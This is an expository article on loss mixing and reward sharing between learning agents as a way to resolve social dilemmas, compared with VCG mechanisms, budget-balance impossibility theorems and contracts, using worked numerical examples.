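# Mixing agents' loss functions to resolve social dilemmas

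## Social dilemmas and the idea of mixing losses

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all of them prefer the outcome in which everyone cooperates. In a shared village forest, for example, each villager profits from every extra tree they cut, but if everyone logs freely, the forest degrades and they all earn less. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use this example to introduce a remedy, a contract under which each villager gives a fixed share of their wood to the others. A villager who overcuts then keeps only part of the proceeds, and one who holds back receives part of the larger harvests that the others bring in later.

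Loss mixing is the general form of that contract. Each agent ordinarily tries to minimise its own loss or, equivalently, maximise its reward, which is the negative of its loss. Under loss mixing, an agent minimises a weighted blend of its own loss and other agents' losses, with the weights constrained to keep the group's total loss unchanged. The same method applied to rewards is called reward sharing. The agents may be people or firms, though most of the recent work concerns learning programs that act in a shared environment. Loss mixing is appealing partly because it doesn't require a coordinator to collect everyone's preferences, unlike the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a well-known central scheme from economics.

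### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest social dilemma has two agents, who each choose once between cooperating and defecting. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, defecting earns the defector 1, while cooperating earns the cooperator nothing and gives the other agent 3. The four possible outcomes follow by addition (agent A's reward comes first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
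| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns A 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. Game theorists call such a choice dominant because it is better whatever the other player does. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the concept. An agent that switches to cooperation by itself falls from 1 to 0, so mutual defection is stable even though both agents would do better under mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could go from 3 to 4 by defecting.

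The dilemma arises because each agent ignores its effect on the other. Cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3, so the total rises by 2, but a selfish agent counts only the change in its own payoff. Economists use the term "externality" for an effect on others that the actor ignores. Loss mixing adds part of that effect to the actor's own loss.

Willis and colleagues define social dilemmas for any number of agents by generalizing this pattern. In a strict social dilemma, whatever the others do, an agent raises the group's total payoff by cooperating but does better for itself by defecting. Everyone also prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. In a partial social dilemma, an agent does better by defecting only for some choices by the others. The requirement that cooperation always raise the group's total excludes games in which the group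 does best when a few members defect. Some earlier definitions admit these games, so a proof about social dilemmas under this definition may not apply to every game called a social dilemma.

The usual measure of how much selfish choices waste is the price of anarchy, which is the total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. Because the numerator uses the worst equilibrium, a value of 1 means that every equilibrium achieves the lowest possible total loss.

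*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the ratio with four drivers who have the same start and destination. When there are two routes, the drivers split evenly between them and each needs 65 minutes. When a shortcut opens between the routes, any single driver can save time by taking it if the others keep to their routes, so all four take it and each needs 80 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone slower. The price of anarchy here is 80/65, or about 1.23.

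The price of anarchy is less informative for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The ratio only makes sense for positive losses, so we first have to convert the rewards, for example by subtracting each from 5. Each agent then loses 2 under mutual cooperation and 4 under mutual defection, which gives a price of anarchy of 2. Subtracting them from 10 instead gives 18/14, or about 1.29, although the agents face the same temptation to defect. The price of anarchy is therefore useful for comparing arrangements within one game on one scale, but it is a poor guide to which of two games is harder to fix.

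### The mixing matrix

With more than two agents, the mixing matrix A records how losses are shared. It has one row and one column per agent, and row i shows how agent i's loss is divided among all the agents, including itself. In the three-agent example below, the first column comes from Gemp and colleagues, and the other two are one way to complete the matrix.

| | to agent 1 | to agent 2 | to agent 3 |
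|---|---|---|---|
| loss of agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| loss of agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| loss of agent 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The diagonal entries, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, are the agents' own weights. An agent's own weight is the fraction of its own loss that it keeps. We write it as Aᵢᵢ, or as s when all agents have the same own weight.

Each agent chooses its row of A, but the weights in its own objective come from its column. Agent i minimises the sum over j of Aⱼᵢfⱼ, where fⱼ is agent j's original loss, so agent 1 minimises 0.9f₁ + 0.3f₂ + 0.5f₃. Agent 1 chose only the 0.9, while agent 2 chose the 0.3 and agent 3 chose the 0.5. Only agent 3 can make agent 1 care about f₃, by giving it a share of that loss. As Willis and colleagues point out, an agent that gives away part of its reward may therefore come out ahead if the recipients start to act in ways that help it.

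The order of the indices is easy to get wrong. Willis and colleagues also define their transfer matrix by rows, but they multiply the rewards by the matrix itself, although their description of the rows requires its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns swapped). The two are the same when the matrix is symmetric, but otherwise the formula as printed would give agents a stake in the wrong neighbours.

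Every row in the example sums to one, and that is the condition of budget balance: transfers neither create nor destroy reward. Two lines are enough to show that the total survives the mixing:

Σᵢ Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ fⱼ = Σⱼ fⱼ (Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ)

= Σⱼ fⱼ, because the entries of each row j sum to one.

Suppose the original losses are 10, 20 and 30. After mixing, agent 1's loss is 9 + 6 + 15 = 30, agent 2's is 1 + 12 + 6 = 19 and agent 3's is 0 + 2 + 9 = 11. The total is 60 before and after mixing. The columns need not sum to 1, and here they sum to 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4.

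Without budget balance, agents could shrink all the weights towards zero and report tiny losses without easing the traffic. Gemp and colleagues rule out money burning, which means letting some of the reward or loss vanish so that a row of weights sums to less than one. They also forbid negative weights, so that no agent gains an incentive to harm another.

In the same example, mixing reduces agent 3's loss from 30 to 11 and raises agent 1's from 10 to 30 before anyone changes their behaviour. A lopsided matrix therefore redistributes losses as well as aligning incentives, and it can leave an agent worse off even when the total improves. How much this matters depends on whether losses are actually transferred between agents. Willis and colleagues have real transfers in mind, which require a binding agreement and a currency that all agents value equally. In the road network, a driver can take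 account of another driver's delay but cannot take it on, so the mixed loss is only the objective the driver uses to choose a route.

At one end of the range is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each agent keeps its own loss, so the game is unchanged. At the other end, every entry is 1/n, where n is the number of agents, and each agent's objective is the group average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives both agents 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. Cooperating now gives an agent 1 more than defecting, whatever the other agent does, so it is the dominant choice.

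Willis and colleagues use the term reward exchange for a symmetrical arrangement between these extremes. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally, so that each of the others receives (1 − s)/(n − 1) of it. Setting s to 1 gives the identity matrix, and setting it to 1/n gives the group average. The Prisoner's Dilemma can be resolved with less sharing than an even split, and how much less depends on the payoffs.

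Mixing losses with equal weights removes conflicts of interest, but a group can still get stuck for lack of coordination. Gemp and colleagues therefore claim a price of anarchy of 1 for the group average only where the average loss has a single local minimum. Without that condition, agents can settle on a worse outcome. For example, suppose two agents each earn 10 if both go left, 1 if both go right, and nothing if they choose different directions. Their interests already coincide, so mixing changes nothing, but going right together is still a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switches alone gets nothing.

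### Where the idea comes from

Social psychologists had the central idea long before anyone applied it to learning programs. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed interdependence theory in 1959 and formalized it in 1978. The theory rests on a distinction between two versions of the same encounter. As Gaines (2016) describes them in *Personality and Close Relationship Processes*, the given situation consists of the objective benefits and costs, before any concern for the partner comes in, and the effective situation consists of the revised benefits and costs on which people actually act.

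McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to agents that learn from rewards. They describe a player who receives a "given matrix" of payoffs, applies an outcome transformation that reflects its preferences, and plays the resulting "effective matrix". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pure altruist, who replaces its own payoff with the other agent's, gets 3 or 4 from cooperating and 0 or 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. A competitor, who subtracts the other agent's payoff from its own, gets 0 or −4 from cooperating and 4 or 0 from defecting, so it has a stronger incentive to defect than a selfish agent does.

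A preference of this kind differs from loss mixing in an important way: it belongs to the agent that acts, and the extra reward it creates isn't taken from anyone else. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses a typical formula, α times the agent's own reward plus β times the reward of others. With both weights at 1, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 6 to each agent and 12 in total, although the game itself provides a total of only 6. Gemp and colleagues and Willis and colleagues both object that such schemes don't explain where the extra reward comes from. This objection matters little when one designer writes the objectives of every agent in a simulation, because the designer can add reward freely. It is serious between independent parties, because a selfish agent has no reason to adopt the preference.

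Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, approach the problem from the designer's side. They start from a "world utility", a score for the behaviour of a whole system, and ask which private utilities the separate learning agents should pursue to make that score high. They present this as an inverse problem because the designer looks for local rules that produce a desired global behaviour, whereas most sciences work out what global behaviour follows from given local rules. Changing the agents' utilities is one of their ways to avoid a tragedy of the commons, and they compare it to antitrust law, which changes what firms gain from monopolistic practices.

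*Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, from the same line of work, gives a test for whether private utilities are aligned with the world utility. In a "factored" system, a change that raises an agent's private utility cannot lower the world utility. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails this test because switching to defection raises the agent's utility by 1 but lowers the pair's total by 2. It passes if each agent's private utility weights all n agents' utilities equally, at 1/n, because every private utility is then a fixed fraction of the total.

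Unlike a regulator, Wolpert and Tumer's designer can choose the agents' whole "psychology", and so does not need auctions or other devices to elicit honest reports. This holds only while one party builds all the agents.

Even a single designer must choose the weights, and for some time people did this by hand. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, had a "team spirit" parameter that its developers raised from 0.3 to 1.0 during training, according to Gemp and colleagues. In the mixing matrix, this lowered each agent's weight on its own loss from 0.76 to 0.2 and raised its weight on each team-mate's loss from 0.06 to 0.2. The agents therefore started fairly close to selfish and ended up minimizing the group's average loss.

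Gemp and colleagues proposed that the agents find the mixture themselves. In their method, D3C (for "decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise"), each agent starts with a weight of 0.99 on its own loss and uses an estimate of the price of anarchy to adjust its row of the matrix during training. Willis and colleagues asked how much weight agents can put on their own losses while cooperation remains each agent's best choice. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extended that question to Markov games, in which play runs over many steps and each action can alter the conditions for the next.

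All of these methods need a measure of how the other agents are doing, and in D3C each agent broadcasts its reward to the rest. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) objects that such a signal is rarely available outside simulation. Autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers, for instance, have no reason to report their objectives to one another. The agents in this paper instead learn a model of their own reward and apply it to what they observe happening to others. In two of three simulated dilemmas, the best of these agents did as well as agents that could read the true rewards. In the third, which involves restraint in harvesting a shared resource, access to the true rewards still gave a higher total. The main experiments gave every agent the same reward function, and an agent's model of its own reward ought to work best for judging others when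 they share that function.

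## When agents can do without a central mechanism

The agents that Mohamed and colleagues studied could not see one another's rewards and had to guess them. With a central mechanism, agents report their rewards instead, but an agent may gain by exaggerating when its report affects what the group does. The standard solution is VCG, in which a coordinator sets payments that make honest reporting each agent's best choice. These payments can cost the group more than the decision is worth, as a small example shows.

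### A project with three agents

Three agents must decide whether to build a project that costs 75, which they would split equally. The project is worth 75 to agent 1 and 5 each to agents 2 and 3. After each pays 25, their net values are +50, −20 and −20. The total is +10, so the group gains by building. But the coordinator doesn't know these values and has to rely on what the agents report.

Under VCG, the coordinator collects the reports, chooses the outcome with the highest reported total, and charges each agent for its effect on the others. Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, give a formula for the payment, which in simplified notation is

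pᵢ = vᵢ − (V − V₋ᵢ)

Here vᵢ is agent i's value for the chosen outcome, V is the highest total the whole group can reach, and V₋ᵢ is the highest total the others could reach without agent i. Agents 2 and 3 alone would not build, so V₋₁ is 0 and agent 1 pays 50 − (10 − 0) = 40. Agents 1 and 3 would build without agent 2, so V₋₂ is 30 and agent 2 pays −20 − (10 − 30) = 0. Agent 3 also pays nothing. Agent 1 pays because its presence changes the decision to building, and its payment equals the 40 that the other two lose as a result.

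Agent 1 cannot lower this charge by changing its report. Any report above 40 gets the project built at a charge of 40, and any report below 40 stops the project and forfeits a gain of 10. Agent 2 could stop the project by reporting −31, but because its report would then change the decision, it would owe the 30 that agents 1 and 3 lose, which is more than the 20 it loses from the project. Honest reporting is thus a dominant strategy. This is a strong form of incentive compatibility, the property that following the rules is each agent's best choice.

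That leaves the 40 that agent 1 pays. If the coordinator burns it, agent 1 ends with 10 and the other two with −20 each, for a total of −30. Not building would have given everyone 0. VCG chose the right outcome, but burning the payment left the group worse off than if nobody had proposed the project. Gemp and colleagues raise this objection to VCG in general, saying that it taxes agents into the best group behaviour and then "burns" the proceeds. The objection is weaker when the coordinator is a seller or a government that can use the money.

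Giving 20 each to agents 2 and 3 would leave the three agents with 10, 0 and 0, but it would also give agent 2 a reason to report −29. The reported total would still be positive, agent 1's charge would rise to 49, and agent 2 would receive 24.50 instead of 20. If agent 3 did the same, the reported total would fall to −8 and the project would not go ahead. A rebate preserves the incentive to report honestly if it does not depend on the recipient's own report. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) looks for ways to return the money under this restriction.

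### Groves payments and equal mixing

VCG belongs to a family of mechanisms named after Theodore Groves. In the simplest of these, the coordinator pays each agent the total value that the others report for the chosen outcome. Agents 2 and 3 would then receive 50 − 20 = 30 each, and agent 1 would pay 40 because the others' values total −40. Each agent ends with 10, the group total. The table compares this with VCG and with equal loss mixing.

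| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the project | 50 | −20 | −20 | 10 |
| Plain Groves payments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| VCG, payment burned | 10 | −20 | −20 | −30 |
| Equal mixing | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 |

Under plain Groves payments, each agent's result is the group total. Under equal mixing, it is one third of the total, and under VCG, it is the total minus V₋ᵢ, a number that agent i cannot influence. A self-interested agent therefore prefers the outcome with the highest total in all three cases.

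Plain Groves payments give each of the n agents the full total, but the outcome produces that total only once, so someone outside the group has to supply the other n − 1 times the total, which is 20 here. VCG uses the terms V₋ᵢ to recover this money, but it collects more than was paid out. Equal mixing gives each agent 1/n of the total, so the shares add up to exactly what the outcome produces.

Equal mixing can do so because it also takes away most of the agent's own value. Groves payments leave that value with the agent and add the values the others report. Under equal mixing, agent 1 gives up 46.67 of its 50, so somebody must know that the project is worth 50 to it. If the others had to rely on agent 1's own report, it could report 41 and keep 9.33 instead of 3.33.

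### Honest reports and a balanced budget

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no redesign of the payments can remove this trade-off entirely. *Learning Optimal Redistribution Mechanisms through Neural Networks* (2018) states their theorem as saying that if a mechanism always picks the best outcome and makes honesty a dominant strategy, its payments cannot, in general, sum to exactly zero. The theorem assumes that an agent's utility is its value minus what it pays, and that the agents' possible values cover a rich enough range. If everyone knew in advance that one agent was indifferent to the outcome, for example, that agent could receive all the money, and the payments would sum to zero.

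Two agents are enough to see the reason. Guo notes that for public projects the Groves mechanisms are the only ones that are both efficient and honest in the dominant-strategy sense. Under any of them, agent 1 pays h₁(v₂) minus agent 2's value if they build, where h₁ can be any function of agent 2's report. Agent 2 pays according to the same rule with the roles swapped. The payments sum to zero only if

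h₁(v₂) + h₂(v₁) = max(v₁ + v₂, 0)

Suppose that each value can be 1 or −1. When both are 1, the right-hand side is 2, and in the other three cases it is 0:

h₁(1) + h₂(1) = 2 and h₁(−1) + h₂(−1) = 0

h₁(1) + h₂(−1) = 0 and h₁(−1) + h₂(1) = 0

Both lines contain the same four terms, but the two equations in the first line add up to 2 and the two in the second add up to 0, so no functions h₁ and h₂ can satisfy all four equations.

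The theorem still allows mechanisms that return close to all of the payments. Ruggiero Cavallo's rule gives each of n agents 1/n of the smallest total payment possible given the other agents' reports. In a one-item auction with bids of 10, 8, 6 and 4, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, 8. For the bidders at 10 and 8, the smallest possible payment is 6, so each gets back 1.50. For the bidders at 6 and 4, it is 8, so each gets back 2. The rule returns 7 of the 8, and no bidder can raise its own rebate by changing its bid. In general, the auctioneer keeps at most 2/n of the price, which is 2% with 100 bidders.

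For auctions of several identical items, Guo and Conitzer found the mechanism that returns the largest guaranteed share of the surplus to the agents. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) explains that the guaranteed share is the fraction the agents get back whatever they bid. According to *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016), Hervé Moulin discovered the same mechanism independently, and it returns a large fraction of the revenue when there are many agents. The budget still doesn't balance exactly, and the imbalance can be large for some sets of valuations.

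These results do not carry over easily to the three-agent project. Cavallo's rule returns nothing there if agents may report any value. If agent 2 had reported +20, no one would have owed anything, so the smallest payment consistent with the reports of agents 1 and 3 is zero, and so is agent 2's rebate. The other two agents' rebates are zero for the same reason.

Public projects have proved harder than auctions, and Guo's paper settles a question that had been open since 2012. Guo measures a mechanism by its worst-case efficiency ratio, which is the agents' total utility after payments as a fraction of the highest possible total, under the least favourable set of values. If the project isn't built, the share of the cost that each agent saves counts as utility. Counted this way, the best total in the example is 85, not building gives 75, and VCG with the payment burned gives 45. The best mechanism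 for three agents guarantees two thirds of the best total, or about 57. The actual total may be higher, but the guaranteed amount is well below the 75 that the group would have without a project.

For large groups, the best earlier guarantee that allowed arbitrary values tended towards one half. Guo constructs a mechanism whose ratio tends to 1 as the number of agents, n, grows, with a shortfall of order 1/log log n. This shrinks very slowly and is still 0.38 for a million agents, before any constant factor. The result removes a theoretical objection to VCG in very large groups, but it guarantees little for groups of realistic size.

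A designer can also balance the budget by giving up some efficiency. Suppose the coordinator ignores agent 3's preferences and gives it whatever the others pay. Agents 1 and 2 together value the project at 30, so they build. Agent 1 pays agent 3 20, the amount agent 2 loses from building. The three agents end with 30, −20 and 0, and the full gain of 10 stays in the group. If the coordinator had ignored agent 1 instead, the other two would not have built and the group would have lost that gain. The coordinator can't know beforehand which agent is safe to ignore, but choosing at random gives an expected total of 6.67, compared with −30 when VCG's payment is burned.

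Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet kept efficiency and exact balance but weakened the honesty requirement. In their mechanism, honest reporting is best for an agent on average if the others are honest. The coordinator pays each agent the expected benefit of its report to the others, who supply the money.

Suppose two agents each value a project at +3 or −1 with equal probability, and they build it unless both report −1. If one agent reports +3, they always build, which is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 to the other agent on average. If it reports −1, they build only when the other agent has +3, which is worth 3/2 = 1.50 to the other agent on average. Each agent receives that average value from the other, so it gets 1 for reporting +3 and 1.50 for reporting −1. Before its own payment to the other agent, an agent with +3 expects 3 + 1 = 4 if it is honest and 1.50 + 1.50 = 3 if it lies. An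 agent with −1 expects −0.50 + 1.50 = 1 if it is honest and −1 + 1 = 0 if it lies.

Those figures leave out what the agent pays the other agent, an amount it cannot influence. This payment averages 1.25, so an agent with value −1 expects to end at −0.25 and would rather stay out. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) raises this as a general problem with the mechanism: an agent that already knows its own preferences may expect to lose by taking part. The coordinator must also know the probability distribution of the agents' values, whereas VCG needs only their reports.

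### What Myerson and Satterthwaite proved

Myerson and Satterthwaite asked whether a mechanism could also satisfy individual rationality, which means that each agent does at least as well by joining as by staying out. They studied a narrow setting in which one seller owns a single indivisible object and one buyer may want it. Each knows its own valuation and treats the other's as a random draw. The draws are independent, and each has a continuous, positive probability density over an interval. The interiors of the two intervals overlap. Both agents care only about their expected gain, and money is worth the same to them whether or not they have the object.

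Under these assumptions, no mechanism can meet the following three conditions at once without an outside subsidy. First, honest reporting is each party's best choice when the other is honest. Second, neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its valuation. Third, the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

When both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is 1/6. That equals the entire expected gain from efficient trade, because the buyer has the higher valuation half the time, by 1/3 on average. Without a subsidy, the best the two parties can do is trade whenever the buyer's valuation is higher by at least 1/4, which still gives an expected gain of 9/64, or about 84% of the maximum. They can reach that level with a simple game in which each side names a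 price and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two.

The theorem's result depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Selling at a price of 2 whenever both are willing meets all three conditions, because neither party can have a valuation between their two possible values. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the result also depends on how the parties value money. Efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. Figueroa's (2026) summary of the theorem, in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, keeps the restrictions to bilateral trade, private information on both sides, and uncertainty about whether there are gains from trade.

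Gemp and colleagues state the theorem without these restrictions. They write that no mechanism can combine efficiency, budget balance, individual rationality and incentive compatibility, and they take incentive compatibility to mean that the resulting behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. This is false as a general claim. Equal mixing in the Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies all four conditions when payoffs are known and the agreement is binding, because neither agent has any private information for a mechanism to extract.

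In many social dilemmas the impossibility doesn't exist, so the broad wording is misleading when it makes mixing look like a compromise forced on its designers. This does little harm to the method itself, because Gemp and colleagues conclude only that a mechanism should aim to satisfy the four conditions approximately, and they claim an absolute guarantee for just one, budget balance.

### Computation and communication

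Gemp and colleagues also give practical reasons to avoid a coordinator. They argue that its task becomes intractable in large populations because it has to collect everyone's preferences and account for an exponentially growing number of interactions. It has to start again whenever preferences change.

The amount of computation VCG needs depends more on the decision than on the number of agents. VCG requires one optimisation for the whole group and one more with each agent left out, so n + 1 for n agents. For a yes-or-no project, each optimisation is a sum, so even with a million agents, the coordinator can add up the reports once and then subtract each one separately from the total. But if just 30 agents each choose between two actions, there are 2³⁰ joint outcomes, more than a billion, and each agent may assign a different value to every one.

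Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, call VCG computationally infeasible for complex problems such as combinatorial auctions, where bidders compete for bundles of items, because it has to find the optimal outcome. Settling for a merely good outcome can remove agents' incentive to be honest. An agent does best by reporting honestly under VCG because the coordinator then maximises exactly what the agent wants it to maximise. If the coordinator's search is imperfect, an agent may do better with a false report that steers the search towards a better result.

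Loss mixing does not solve these hard problems either. It leaves the search to the agents, who improve their behaviour step by step and may stop at a local optimum. Gemp and colleagues describe a two-agent game in which the lowest total loss is −1. Even when both agents minimise the average loss, they can settle at −0.75 from some starting points. VCG requires the exact optimum before anyone acts, whereas mixing gives the agents a reason to look for it. Mixing has an advantage when preferences keep changing, because the agents can keep learning without a new round of reports, although they need time to catch up.

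Mixing also requires communication. D3C agents broadcast their rewards to one another, and the mixing matrix for n agents has n² entries, or 100 for ten agents and a trillion for a million. A yes-or-no decision under VCG needs only n reports, so the central mechanism scales better for such decisions.

Oh and Smith (2008), in *A Few Good Agents*, propose a measure for such comparisons. Their "price of monarchy" is the amount of communication a coordinating method needs divided by the amount a system without cooperation needs, and they compare it with the price of anarchy. In one of their examples, n commuters choose between a metro that always takes n minutes and a road that takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If they all drive, each needs n minutes. If half of them take the metro, the average falls to 3n/4, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. For 1,000 commuters, a coordinator who knows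 the travel times could achieve this split with 500 instructions. If each commuter instead received every other commuter's travel time, they would receive 999,000 numbers in total each day.

Gemp and colleagues recognise the problem and point out that sending a single reward takes little communication compared with sending an agent's whole strategy. They suggest that agents could share with only a random or small selection of others, but leave that to future work. They also concede that the exact form of their update, in which each agent differentiates through the others' losses, cannot scale to large populations, so their learning agents use noisy trials of new weights instead.

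The main experiments in the D3C paper used at most ten agents, in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents had exact gradients. The tests with trial-and-error learning used at most five, in a simulated game called Cleanup. These experiments are therefore too small to show whether D3C handles large populations better than a coordinator would.

### Failures and dishonest computation

The other practical objection to a coordinator is that the whole system stops if it fails. Gemp and colleagues contrast such a system with market economies and ant colonies, which often survive the loss of individual members. One response is to have the agents do the coordinator's work. Parkes and Shneidman credit Feigenbaum and colleagues with starting this line of research, which produced distributed algorithms that need little computation and communication, including one for routing traffic between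 the internet's networks. But Parkes and Shneidman object that this research did not consider whether a self-interested agent would choose to run the algorithm as instructed.

In the three-agent project, agent 1 has an incentive to distort the calculation of its own charge. It pays 40 because agents 2 and 3 would do best without the project. If agent 1 helps calculate the best outcome for those two, it can conceal the option of not building. The coordinator then finds nothing better for them than the project itself, and agent 1's charge drops to zero.

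Parkes and Shneidman therefore divide the computation so that no agent controls the part that sets its own payment. Alternatively, they give the same calculation to several agents and punish any that deviate. Following the algorithm is then an equilibrium. As long as the others follow it, an agent has no reason to depart from it, even if it knows everyone's private values. This is weaker than the dominant-strategy honesty of central VCG, because an agent now has to rely on the others to follow the algorithm.

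Their design also keeps a centre, which communicates with every agent over a trusted channel, chooses among the candidate outcomes and enforces the result. This relieves the centre of most of the computing but leaves it as a single point of failure. Later work combined incentives with algorithms for problems where many agents must agree on the values of shared variables. *BB-M-DPOP* introduces M-DPOP as the first distributed optimisation protocol to implement VCG faithfully, meaning that self-interested agents have no reason to deviate from it. So the claim that VCG needs a central computer is too strong, although somebody must still collect the payments.

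Loss mixing does not depend on a central computer, and the group can still do well when some agents defect. Gemp and colleagues analyse their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma when part of the group ignores the scheme. With ten players and the settings of their main experiment, each player loses 9 if all are selfish and 8.1 if all cooperate. If three players remain selfish, their formula gives the other seven a loss of about 8.14 each, so the cooperators keep nearly all of their gain. The game is unusually favourable, however, because each player prefers the others to defect against one another, and the three selfish players suffer when the seven cooperate, whereas a defector in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma benefits from the others' cooperation.

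Agents that mix losses depend on one another in a different way. If one stops broadcasting its loss, the others can't fully compute their own objectives, and if it broadcasts in a different unit, they pursue the wrong ones. Suppose agent 2 in the three-agent project states its loss in cents, as −2,000, while the others use dollars. The apparent total falls from +10 to −1,970, and the group abandons a worthwhile project. VCG has the same weakness, because it also adds up the agents' values and assumes that money measures them all on one scale.

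### Private and observed losses

The two methods differ most in what they assume about information. VCG elicits values that only the agents know, and giving agents an incentive to be honest leaves a surplus or some other imperfection. Loss mixing starts from losses that the agents can already observe, so it doesn't need that incentive. A coordinator that could observe everyone's losses would not need VCG payments either.

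Assuming that agents know one another's payoffs is harmless in many simulated dilemmas. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, point out that private preferences may not make sense in a social dilemma whose payoffs all parties know. They still use a central planner, but it adjusts incentives based on what the agents do, without asking them to report their preferences. Having a central planner and eliciting private information are therefore separate choices, and objections to one may not apply to the other.

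Yang and colleagues also warn that giving every agent the average payoff is known to be suboptimal, because an equal division of income leads to low productivity. The low productivity comes from sharing only the part of the payoff that others can see, so it is consistent with the case for equal mixing. Suppose that the effort of an hour's work lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and the work adds 3 to the income of a group of ten. If the group shares only income equally, the agent loses 1 and receives 0.30, so it does not work. If the group shares the loss from effort as well, the agent gains (3 − 1)/10 = 0.20, so it works. But the others can measure income much more easily than effort. If they have to ask the agent how hard the hour was, it can gain by exaggerating, so they need a way to make honesty the agent's best choice.

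## Choosing between shared outcomes, payments for actions and contracts

Loss mixing gives agents a share in one another's outcomes, which is hard to do when part of an outcome, such as effort, is hidden. Agents can instead pay one another for particular actions, such as an hour's work, or sign a contract that sets in advance which events trigger a payment and how large it will be.

Shared outcomes, payments for actions and contracts can all resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, in which cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. If each agent gives the other 30% of its reward, an agent that cooperates loses 0.70 and gains 0.90 from its share of the other's reward. If each agent instead pays the other 1.50 for cooperating, the payment exceeds the 1 that the cooperator loses. If both sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator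 1.50, defecting against a cooperator earns 2.50, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The methods differ in what the agents have to observe, how much they have to agree on, and whether anyone can back out.

### Sharing outcomes

The "team spirit" of OpenAI Five is one of the simplest forms of outcome sharing. Each agent's training reward is (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team average, where τ is the team spirit. A low value early in training makes it easier for agents to learn which of their own actions earn rewards, and a higher value later makes them take account of their team-mates' rewards.

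*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a second training run, called Rerun, in which the developers raised τ from 0.3 to 0.8 after about 13 days. At 0.8, each of the five agents puts a weight of 0.36 on its own reward and 0.16 on each team-mate's. The developers planned to raise τ to 1.0, the final value in the original run, but Rerun reached the original system's skill first, so full sharing was evidently not necessary to play at that level. However, they lacked the resources to compare schedules at this scale and do not claim that theirs was the best, so it is unclear from this run how much team spirit contributed.

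In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), McKee and colleagues also left the choice to the designer, but gave their agents a preference instead of a share. The preference is a "social value orientation", a psychological term for how a person likes to divide resources between themselves and others. The designer sets a target division of reward between the agent and the others, and the agent's training reward depends on that target. Targets can differ between agents. In two simulated games, McKee and colleagues compared populations with a mixture of targets to populations in which every agent had the same one. Their results suggest that agents from the mixed populations learned better policies that also generalised further. These preferences involve no payments, so the budget constraint described in the first section does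 not apply to them.

Agents can also set the shares themselves, as they do in D3C. In LToS, a method by Yi and colleagues, agents exchange rewards only with their neighbours. They vary the exchange as they learn, which helps them to act collectively, according to Willis and colleagues. Sharing only with neighbours greatly reduces communication. If each of 1,000 agents shares with four neighbours, the group needs 5,000 weights instead of the million in a full mixing matrix. But an agent then has no stake in the outcomes of agents further away, so a factory that shares with the houses next door would still ignore the pollution it sends downstream.

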